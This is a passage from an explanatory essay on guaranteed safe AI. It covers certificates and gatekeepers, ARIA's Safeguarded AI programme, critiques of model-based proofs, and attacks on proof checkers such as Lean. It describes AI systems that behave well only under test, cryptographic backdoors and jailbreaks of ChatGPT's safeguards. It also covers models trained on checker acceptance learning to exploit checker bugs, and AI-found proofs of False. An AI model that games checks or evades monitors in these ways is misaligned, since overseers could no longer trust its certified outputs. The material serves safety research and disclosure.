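- At every level in between, the average of the two possible next values is no higher than the current value. At 37, for example, the average of 0.36 and 0.38 is 0.37.

If the shortfall starts at 1, then V starts at 0.01, and its average never rises above that, however long the emergency lasts. If the probability of a blackout were q, the average would eventually be at least q, because V is 1 in a blackout. So q is at most 1 per cent. The checker checked one step from each level and did not have to follow the possible paths.

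Mathematicians call such a function a *supermartingale*. Engineers can't write one by hand for a realistic grid whose controller is a neural network, but they may be able to train a second network to act as the function. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for the British programme that Dalrymple started, calls this a *neural certificate*. Ammann expects it to be much easier to check than to find. Checking it still takes more work than in the toy example, because the conditions must hold at every state the grid can reach, including states that never came up in training.

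### Grades of model, specification and proof

These examples are near the formal end of a wide range. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked, not by how practical they are.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
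| 2 | An AI system that generates models of causes and probabilities. People test whether it gives enough weight to particular models of their own |
| 3 | Models of causes and probabilities, perhaps drafted with AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

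Level 5 suits claims about a program alone, such as that it adds binary numbers correctly. Level 4 is extremely demanding and would still leave gaps, because whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on physics and also on facts about human cells that somebody has to observe. A system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

| Level | Safety specification |
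|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | People judge the system by their intuitions |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal rules written by AI in separate parts, with people auditing every part |
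| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express |
| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want in any situation |

The rule against power shortages belongs at level 3. A general rule against harm is much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one possible definition, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some normal standard and a different event would have led to a better one. By this definition, a controller causes harm if it cuts off a hospital when it could have cut off an empty warehouse. But someone has to choose the normal standard and give a value to every outcome, and Dalrymple and colleagues call applying the definition in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge". Dalrymple suggests a narrower rule that limits the probability of injuries that would not have happened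 if the AI controller had done nothing.

The third scale has eleven levels, some of which differ only slightly:

| Levels | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests: first improvised, then standardised, then randomly varied |
| 4–5 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures, at level 5 with access to the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 7 it starts where failures seem most likely |
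| 8 | The same, with a calculation of how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. They think level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the checker.

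Their definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser than this, because it also admits estimates that become accurate only as the computation continues. Dalrymple widened the British programme to include methods at level 7. The certificate could then be a record of a random search, and the checker would confirm that the random numbers came from a public source, so the producer could not pick lucky ones. But a finite search at level 7 gives the consumer an estimate of the risk with no limit on its error. That is much weaker than the proof about the four generators, although both can be called "guaranteed safe".

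### Why tests are not enough for them

Dalrymple and colleagues value tests for finding faults, but argue that a system can pass them all and still be dangerous. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could also plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that only a secret input triggers, and use cryptography to make it very hard to detect. A system that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during tests.

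Showing that a failure probability is small also takes a lot of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its human driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car that fails once every million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing that test without a failure. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million miles would take about three million miles without a failure. For the grid, showing with the same confidence that the chance of a shortage is below one in a million per decision would take about three million decisions without a shortage, or more than 28 years at one decision every five minutes. A simulator could run them faster, but a simulator is also a world model, so the test result would depend on its accuracy.

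Test results also go out of date when conditions change. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive towards self-driving cars as they get used to them. A proof has the same weakness if its model is outdated, but the model's assumptions are written down, so a regulator can challenge them.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence for mathematical models but weaker evidence for formal proof, because engineers achieved most of that improvement with calculations and safety margins that no machine checked. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves want developers to combine tests that need few resources with stronger methods as these become available.

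### The gate, the monitor and the fallback

Dalrymple calls his version of the scheme a *gatekeeper*. In outline, it works like this:

1. People write the world model and the specification with help from AI tools, audit both, and decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. An untrusted AI system proposes a plan or a complete controller, along with a certificate.
3. The gate admits the proposal only if the checker confirms that the certificate establishes the required bound. Otherwise the AI system can use the error message or a counterexample to try again.
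4. While the controller runs, a monitor compares what the sensors report with what the world model allows.
5. If the two disagree, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup controller.

Researchers had long discussed "boxing" a powerful AI system, or restricting its channels to the outside world. Here, boxing means requiring a valid certificate for every output before it can take effect.

The gate can verify a controller once, before anyone uses it, or verify each action as it comes up. Verifying a controller in advance means covering every situation it might face, and there may be far too many to cover. Verifying each action avoids this, but the verifier has to be fast enough to keep up with the controller. Engineers can also use the verifier during training to exclude actions that the gate would reject.

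Suppose the plan with four generators is running and demand reaches 1,050 megawatts. The generators can easily supply this, but the model allowed for at most 1,000, so the certificate no longer applies. The monitor switches control to the backup controller, which might start every available generator and, if necessary, disconnect some customers in a fixed order. Switching the controller off would be unsafe, as it would be in a moving car. The backup controller may perform worse, but its guarantee should rest on weaker assumptions and so hold in more situations.

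Some errors in the model would take the monitor much longer to detect. If generators fail once in 500 intervals instead of once in 1,000, no single reading looks wrong, and the difference emerges only after thousands of intervals. A sudden failure might also do its damage before the backup controller can act. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how long a certificate remains valid. When it expires, the system must get a new one or move to a safe mode. The time limit also makes verification easier, because the proof covers a shorter period.

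They also see a use for certificates between parties that don't trust each other. Some nuclear treaties were possible because each side could verify what the other was doing. AI developers or governments could similarly check each other's certificates against a specification they had all agreed on.

### What ARIA set out to build

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, started a programme called Safeguarded AI to build such a gatekeeper. Its director, Dalrymple, planned three areas of work. The first would create a common mathematical language and software for world models, specifications and certificates. The second would adapt advanced AI systems to write the world models, find the proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. The third would apply the results.

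Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with an AI system that outperformed existing operations and was more robust than them in at least one narrow field, such as grid balancing. He was looking for a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

He also hoped to change the incentives of rival AI developers. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they would have good reason to agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees, provided the safe route took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

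ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* pages list 22 theory projects meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages. ARIA also funded teams to prepare applications, including a power grid project called SAGEflex. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, a central operator cannot feasibly direct all the small devices at the edges of a grid, such as home batteries. Groups of AI controllers could learn to coordinate them, but the industry has not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. The team planned to write safety specifications, a graded series of test problems, and software that could later work with the gatekeeper.

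The results in PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* include a method for coordinating large numbers of these devices within the network's limits, and evidence that AI data centres could help stabilise a grid's frequency. Both are about controlling a grid, and a gatekeeper would still need a certificate for the resulting controller.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, and had funded up to five teams to write full proposals. In November 2025 it announced that it had cancelled the award. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the director said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help, and that he would probably have rejected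 all the applicants.

ARIA then dropped the planned second round of applications to physical systems but let the first-round projects finish. The demonstrations were meant to offer a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it dropped the second round because this plan assumed developers might not release high-risk systems openly, and events have proved that assumption false.

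Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 framework, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In May 2026 Ammann published a new plan that allocates the £18 million to the mathematical tools. She thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. A controller with a monitor and a backup remains one possible application. The programme has a total budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027.

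So far, ARIA has reported preparatory work but no working gatekeeper for any physical system. A team studying medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. The team is now working with companies to build and test AI tools.

The new priority is cybersecurity, for which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals offered £20 million. According to the call, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI can greatly reduce that effort. In each eight-week cycle, teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent team then spends a week trying to break it, because a specification may be incomplete or the assumptions behind a proof may fail in practice. The last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the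 next target. ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims that include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. The call set the first start date as 1 September 2026, so there has been little time for results.

This brings the programme closer to proof-carrying code. ARIA limits its claim to "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending data to a machine, and excludes deceived employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information. It estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of all cyberattacks. With this narrower scope, the world model mostly has to describe processors, programs and networks, which engineers understand far better than they understand human behaviour.

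ARIA also restates the principle behind proof-carrying code: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of the search for proofs, but Ammann says it is an open question how much the programme's success will depend on AI systems being aligned and reliable. In her plan, AI agents also help to write the world models and specifications, and a checker that takes those as given cannot detect errors in them.

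## The sceptical view: a proof concerns a model, not the world

If a checker's axioms and definitions misdescribe a computer, a power grid or a human body, the checker can accept a flawless proof of a claim that is false of the real thing. Sceptics raised this problem, and questioned whether anybody reads such proofs, long before Necula and Lee attached proofs to packet filters. Their arguments have returned in the dispute over guaranteed safe AI.

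### Proofs that nobody reads

Program proofs are almost as old as programs. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates Alan Turing's proof of a small program to 1948. Thirty years later, many computer scientists hoped that such proofs would make software as certain as mathematics. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that these colleagues misunderstood why people believe mathematics.

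In their account, a proof is a message. A mathematician explains it to colleagues and, if they find it interesting, circulates a draft. Referees read it. After publication, other mathematicians restate the result in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. Each step is another chance to find a mistake, and mathematicians come to believe a theorem because it has held up through all of these steps.

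Program proofs go through none of this. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. Nobody would read that proof or sketch it on a napkin for a friend. The programmer could only accept it on blind faith or ignore it.

They also doubted that anyone could build such a verifier. They cited Albert Meyer's calculation that a computer able to decide the truth of formulas up to a thousand bits long in a simple theory would fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of protons. Real programs also change constantly, and a proof about one program might not carry over to another that differs by a single line.

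Even a working verifier worried them, because of what they called the Titanic effect. Designers who are sure a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, the damage is enormous. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified software, had made no special provision for run-time errors, because verified programs should not have any.

The article was provocative and still annoys people. Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach* that when an editor chose it for a collection of classic computer science papers, one of the editor's colleagues complained of its "polemical overreach".

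Some of the sceptics' predictions have failed. De Millo and colleagues wrote that the verifier's message would never read "VERIFIED", but people have since verified an operating-system kernel, and AI systems now verify thousands of small programs. Meyer's computer had to decide every formula up to a certain length, whereas a producer has to prove only the formulas that come from programs somebody wants to run. Changes still break proofs, as the Fermat team found when it moved to a newer version of Lean. But at the $1.35 per proof that Serbanuta and colleagues paid, a developer could often afford to prove a small program again after every change.

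### What people still have to read

If a checker is sound, people can gain confidence in a proof by reading the checker instead of the proof, contrary to the premise of the argument about readers. A kernel applies the same rules to line 19,000 as to line 1, and it needs no informal sketch of the proof. People still have to read the kernel and the specification, but these can be short enough to go through the social process that De Millo and colleagues describe. Many people can study the 700 lines of HOL Light's kernel, argue about them and write their own versions.

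One of the article's own stories supports this reply. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same mathematical object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. De Millo and colleagues conclude that a proof by itself does little to raise confidence in a theorem. But both of the original proofs depended on complicated calculations, which machines check more reliably than people do. Because the results contradicted each other, at least one of those proofs could not have been turned into a formal proof that a sound checker would accept.

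Machine checking also doesn't have to replace the social process. Referees who receive a checked proof can spend their time on whether the result is new and interesting. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, describes adding machine-checked proofs to four of his own research projects, starting as a beginner. The proofs took him a few weeks each, while the rest of the work on the four projects took about a year. He estimates that checking the proofs in two other papers would take a few months per paper, because the proof assistants' libraries lack the necessary background. Bernstein warns against drawing general conclusions from one person's experience, but his experience hardly fits the claim that only a fanatic would attempt machine checking.

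Nobody learns why a theorem is true from a proof that nobody reads. That loss matters in mathematics, but it matters little when an operating system only has to check whether a packet filter is safe. The Titanic effect is harder to dismiss because it concerns what people do after a proof succeeds. The article's warning that scientists "should not confuse mathematical models with reality" is also harder to dismiss.

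### Programs and machines

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in a physical machine. He argued that deduction can settle what follows from an algorithm's definition, but only experience can show whether a particular machine will behave as its description says. He concluded that a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

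The article caused an uproar. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the purpose of verification, which was never to provide an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019) offers a short refutation in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. A specification such as "the program stops or it does not stop" is true whatever happens, so a one-step proof shows that any program meets it, even one running on real hardware. Ladkin concludes that verification is possible.

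This disproves the claim that nobody can ever verify a running program. But Ladkin's specification would also hold if the computer were on fire. Fetzer's point survives for any specification that requires the machine to do something, and it is compatible with what his critics said about the purpose of verification. A useful theorem about a program has the form:

> If the machine behaves as described, the program meets its specification.

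Deduction can establish the whole sentence, but only evidence about the machine can establish the part after "if".

Designers of proof-carrying code accepted that a proof concerns a model, not the world, so Appel's group counted their description of the Sparc processor among the things that had to be trusted.

Engineers can also replace one physical assumption with a more basic one. On the Pentium chip with the division error, even a program proved correct would have printed wrong answers, because its proof would have assumed that the chip divides correctly. A proof about the chip's circuit design could have exposed the error. That proof would still have assumed that the factory built the circuit as designed and that the transistors worked, so it could not have revealed a defective transistor in a particular chip.

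### A correct program in a faulty lander

According to Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified that internal bugs would not make the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance fail. The rover landed safely in 2021, but the proof did not cover the physics of landing, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the software from working.

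A much simpler, imaginary lander shows what goes wrong in such a case. It keeps its altitude in memory and starts its braking engine at 20 metres. The proof that the engine starts in time is short:

1. At 20 metres, the lander writes the number 20 to memory.
2. A read from memory returns the last number written there.
3. The program reads the number and starts the engine if it is 20 or less.
4. So the engine starts at 20 metres.

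In binary, 20 is 0010100. Suppose a faulty memory cell flips the first digit, which is worth 64. The number is now 1010100, or 84, so the program leaves the engine off and the lander crashes. The checker was correct, because step 4 follows from the other three. But step 2 was an assumption about the hardware, and it was false in this lander.

Engineers can protect the lander by weakening the assumption. If the program stores three copies of the altitude and uses the majority value, the proof needs only the assumption that at most one copy is wrong. That is true much more often, though a power surge could still corrupt all three.

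Dickson also notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites one analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. Taken at face value, these figures imply that perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent. They are historical averages over very different spacecraft, so they are a poor guide to the risk for a modern lander, but they do show how much can go wrong outside what a software proof covers.

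### Why a one per cent doubt dominates

Suppose that a valid proof limits the probability of failure to one in a billion, according to the model. The consumer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits a mechanism that matters. If it does, the proof provides no limit at all, and the probability of failure could be as high as 1. So the most the consumer can conclude is:

> P(failure) ≤ 0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01000000099

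Nearly all of this total comes from the 1 per cent doubt, which is ten million times the proved limit. The total would hardly change if the producer found a better proof, with a limit of one in a trillion, but it would halve if the consumer found evidence that halved the doubt.

The 1 per cent is an upper bound, and the true risk may be far lower. If the missing mechanism caused a failure in only one case in a thousand, the total risk would be about one in 100,000, still ten thousand times the proved figure.

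The formula that Dalrymple and colleagues give for model error, (1 − ε)^n, treats the error as a new risk at every step. But a mechanism missing from the model is missing at every step. If 100 power grids rely on the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it omits a mechanism, there is a 1 per cent chance that all the grids have this problem and a 99 per cent chance that none does. A second checker or a different proof of the same theorem doesn't help, because both start from the same model.

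Engineers need observations to reduce the doubt, which brings back the testing that a proof was supposed to make unnecessary. To support a failure rate of one in a billion, they would need about three billion operations without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for self-driving cars.

A model is easier to check against the world when many systems share it. Every program that runs on a type of processor also tests the description of that processor, so evidence builds up quickly. No comparable evidence exists for a model of how an unknown virus affects people.

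### Dickson's case against guarantees about AI

Dickson directs this argument at Tegmark and Omohundro and at Dalrymple and colleagues. His main example is the DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make anything harmful. He argues that a proof would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body over several years. The most advanced cell simulation he found, from 2022, covered 20 minutes of simulated time for one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

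A simulation also needs data about its starting state. Dickson cites a project in which Google researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares demanding a proof about DNA to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

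Dickson thinks proofs about conversation are even harder. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot's answers will not spread misinformation. The recipient might post an answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer cannot know whose mind to model. It is also unclear how to define misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

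Dickson also doubts that outsiders could rely on such proofs. A proof about a DNA machine concerns the machine in the design documents. The buyer has to check that the machine on the bench matches them, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing faults, and might have to take it apart to do so. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect anything. This problem hardly arose with packet filters, because the consumer checked the code and then ran that same code on its own computer.

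Dickson expects AI systems to help mainly with proofs, and less with building the missing models. Experts have already put millions of hours into modelling physics and biology, and he doubts that adding AI systems of only human ability would soon make much difference. The Fermat and VeriContest results support his expectation about proofs, but they don't show whether an AI system can build a trustworthy model of a cell.

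### What the defenders answered

A commenter on Dickson's post found his criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest claims reasonable, if uncharitable, but objected that he had treated the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as essentially the same. Martinez Suñe made a similar objection. Dickson had written that the advocates mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of zero, but in the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the specification can permit a small probability of harm.

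The fullest reply is Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, agrees that the guarantees concern a model and that every model is imperfect. She claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will definitely succeed. She argues that any plan for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

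Her main answer to Dickson is that a model can be accurate without being exact, as long as the possibilities it allows include everything that can really happen. For example, a model that puts the temperature below 50 is accurate whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. Engineers call such a model a *sound over-approximation*. It doesn't require complete data about the starting state, because it can include every state that fits the measurements.

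Caution of this kind has a price, which the power-grid example from the previous section can show. The model there limited demand to 1,000 megawatts, and the accepted plan used four generators of 400 megawatts each and a 200-megawatt battery. Suppose the engineers are unsure about the limit and raise it to 1,200:

- With four generators, two failures now cause a shortage, because the other two and the battery supply only 1,000 megawatts. There are six pairs, so the bound is six in a million, and the consumer rejects the plan.
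- With five generators, a shortage takes three failures. There are ten groups of three, so the bound is ten in a billion, and the consumer accepts the plan.

The wider model is more likely to be true of the real grid, but plans need one more generator to pass. If the engineers widen it again to allow a storm that disables every generator at once, and give no probability for the storm, the model becomes very hard to prove wrong but useless, because no plan can pass.

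So the dispute is about whether a model can cover enough possibilities to include what really happens, but few enough that a useful system can still be proved safe. Ammann's example of a good simplification comes from a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but replacing it with three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. She notes, however, that this simplification has no proven error limit. A controller that must not cause a blackout needs such a limit, unlike a robot that can occasionally lose a point.

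One commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that such models are feasible and useful. The commenter liked the idea of monitoring a system while it runs, but thought it pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That objection fails if the guarantee is conditional, because the monitor checks for signs that the condition no longer holds.

Monitoring requires a way back to safety. Ammann describes a design called the *black-box simplex architecture*, in which the verifier only has to show that, for the next few steps, a simple backup controller could still take over and return the system to a safe state. This is much easier to prove than that the advanced controller will always behave safely. The design suits a vehicle that can brake or a grid that can disconnect customers, but it can't help after a virus is released, because no backup controller can recall it.

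### From software to persuasion

Whether a model is good enough therefore depends on the domain and on the property that somebody wants to prove.

| Domain | What the model has to describe | Is it good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A programming language or a processor's instructions | Yes, for what happens inside a working computer |
| Chips | The circuit design, and how often parts fail | Yes for the design. Physical faults need measured failure rates |
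| Power grids | Equipment, demand and weather | Plausibly, for narrow properties over short periods |
| Biology | The effects of a molecule or virus on people | No, though simpler rules about DNA sequences are possible |
| Persuasion | How people react to what they read and hear | No |

The case for verifying software is strong because people designed the languages and processors and wrote down how they should work. The formal descriptions can still contain mistakes, but engineers can look for them by running programs and comparing the results, as Serbanuta and colleagues did. Critics also see value in verifying software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work. Another commenter on Ammann's post dismissed most of the programme as close to "vaporware" but thought that better software security could make part of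 it worthwhile. In 2026 ARIA turned its programme towards cybersecurity, where the two sides disagree least.

It is less certain that power grids can be modelled well enough. Engineers understand generators and power lines well, and operators can measure how often equipment fails. But demand and weather depend on the world outside the grid, and ARIA has not yet reported a working gatekeeper that would test such a model. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. Dickson observes that their developers use formal verification for properties of the onboard models, but that no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

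In biology, much depends on what the DNA machine has to guarantee. The commenter who defended Dalrymple and colleagues pointed out that Tegmark and Omohundro also mention a modest version, a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That proof only has to cover how the machine checks each order against a list and whether it then makes the sequence it checked. Biologists use ordinary evidence to decide what goes on the list. A list of forbidden sequences would miss a new virus, while a list of permitted sequences would stop it but also prevent researchers from ordering anything new until somebody had approved it.

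The defenders of guaranteed safe AI have the least to offer on persuasion. Ammann had written that the approach is meant for systems that may be unsafe to talk to, because they could model and exploit human psychology. A reader of her post asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Assuming that a person who reads a message might do anything would be sound, but it would lead the gate to block every message.

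The same reader suggested that the proposal might amount to using such systems only for tasks where a verifier can confirm that an answer is correct and that no other answer would be. Uniqueness matters because a system with only one acceptable answer cannot choose its words to influence the person reading them. The reader asked what share of economically valuable work consists of such tasks.

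## Can a small checker withstand a producer that attacks it?

A sound checker rejects every certificate for a false claim, but a real checker may wrongly accept a few unusual ones. How much this matters depends on who chooses the certificates. Intel estimated that the Pentium's division error would affect about one in nine billion random divisions, so most users would never have encountered it. But anyone who knew which numbers triggered the error could produce a wrong answer at will.

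A bug in a proof assistant's kernel works the same way. The kernel may have checked millions of ordinary proofs correctly and still lack a check that matters only for a definition no honest user would write. A hostile producer will look for that definition. A single bug may let the producer prove *False*, the statement that never holds. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the producer can then use that proof to certify that an unsafe program is safe.

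A producer can attack a checker without intending to deceive it. If a claim is false, the checker can accept only certificates that exploit a bug, so a producer that keeps trying until something passes is searching for bugs. Suppose the checker accepts one in a billion wrong proofs. A producer that submits a billion wrong proofs of false claims then has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. Training can make this worse, because developers who reward a model whenever the checker accepts also reward any exploit the model happens to find.

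### Honest and malicious proofs

Lean's reference manual distinguishes between honest and malicious proofs. An honest proof is an attempt at a valid one, though it may contain mistakes, as may the programs that helped write it. A malicious proof is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual classifies all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whatever the AI system was trying to do.

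The manual recommends light checks for honest work. A double tick beside a theorem in the editor means that the kernel has accepted its proof, although an earlier theorem it relies on may still contain a `sorry`. Listing the theorem's axioms reveals any such `sorry`. The lean4checker tool goes further by running the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches programs that add a theorem to Lean's records without proving it.

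These checks can all fail against a malicious file, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. Such a program can change how Lean interprets the theorem statement, or take over the user's computer, after which no later check can be trusted. Necula and Lee's operating system was safer in this respect, because it ran none of the producer's code until it had finished checking the proof.

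In May 2025, before Lean had a standard answer to this problem, Rute (2025) asked on the Lean community's forum for a checker that people could reasonably rely on for AI-generated proofs and proofs submitted for a bounty. He wanted developers to treat any way of bypassing it as seriously as a kernel bug, even if the fault lay outside the kernel.

### Asking an AI system to prove False

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin tested how well an AI system could attack such checkers. He gave Claude Opus 4.6 tips from experts and had it look for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, and none in Lean's official kernel. Nanoda is the independent Lean checker that the Fermat team later used.

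The failure to find a bug was encouraging for Lean, but it was weak evidence of soundness because the search used only one model with one set of tips. More capable models found several bugs within the next five months.

In a talk, Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean in 2013, tells users that they need to trust only the small kernel, and points them to several independent implementations of it, so no single one has to be perfect. Lean can export a finished proof, so anyone can write another program to check it. Programs written by different people in different languages are unlikely to contain the same mistakes, and a bogus proof would have to get past every program. According to a talk from Lean (2026), a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would have caught alone.

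Stérin's results fit this argument. Claude found no invalid proof that the official kernel accepted, so that kernel would presumably have rejected the two that nanoda accepted. But the argument assumes that the checkers have different weaknesses and that no single proof exploits several at once.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, repeating this gives

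> 6 → 3 → 10 → 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. It is almost a century old, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Lean's developers later explained what had happened in a postmortem, which skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length.

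The official kernel's bug concerned definitions that nest a new data type inside an existing one, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. Some existing types have a parameter that their contents never mention, and the kernel dropped those parameters from the auxiliary type without checking that they made sense. A meaningless expression used as one of these parameters could lead to a proof of False.

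Ordinary Lean code would not have triggered this bug, because the part of Lean that reads source text checks the parameters first. Only a program that sent its definition straight to the kernel could skip that check.

nanoda did check the parameters. But it had an unrelated bug in expressions that extract one field from a record, where it failed to verify the name of the record's type. Kumar's file put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the position that the official kernel didn't check, so it passed both.

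The repairs were quick:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 July | Lean releases a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| About 21 July | nanoda's developer fixes the field bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported |
| 25 July | Kumar publishes the Collatz file |
| 28 July | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of False and reports the kernel bug. The developers propose a fix within an hour and release it the same day |

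The file exploited a nanoda bug that Chen had just reported. Kumar thought this was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

The developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the file needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. The release notes for Lean (2026) give the same advice. Updating is sensible, but it only helps once somebody has reported a bug. Just before the nanoda fix, the newest versions of both checkers presumably had these bugs, and a producer who knew about both could have deceived a consumer who followed this advice.

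A third checker, Lean4Lean, would not have been a reliable tiebreaker, because its code for data types is ported from the official kernel and had the same gap. Translating a program into another language removes some kinds of error, such as misuse of memory, but a faithful translation does not add checks that are missing from the original.

### Do checkers fail independently?

If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million, and their failures are independent, both will accept only one in a trillion. Engineers once hoped to make critical software reliable on the same principle, by having separate teams write versions of a program. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification,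 and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but 1,255 of the cases made more than one program fail, and two cases made eight fail. This was far more overlap than independence would predict. Programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

Proof checkers have since supplied some evidence of their own. In August 2026, Lean (2026) fixed three more ways to reach a proof of False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after finding them with the company's internal models:

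- To save time, the kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and combined those results. Its answer to a new question could therefore depend on which questions came earlier, while other parts of the kernel relied on consistent answers.
- The kernel has to tell propositions from ordinary data, because it treats all proofs of a proposition as interchangeable. For some malformed expressions, it answered "not a proposition" when it should have rejected them.
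- The *runtime*, the supporting code that manages a program's memory, counts how many references there are to each object. This counter could overflow and corrupt the memory.

Together with the Collatz bug, these give four cases in which the official kernel was wrong.

| Fault in Lean | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (July) | Checked them, but the older version had a separate bug | Had the same fault |
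| Inconsistent answers about equality | Rejected both of the exploits | No result reported |
| Mistaken test for propositions | Accepted the bogus proof | Probably unaffected |
| Overflowing counter | Unaffected, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime | Runs on the same runtime, because it is a Lean program |

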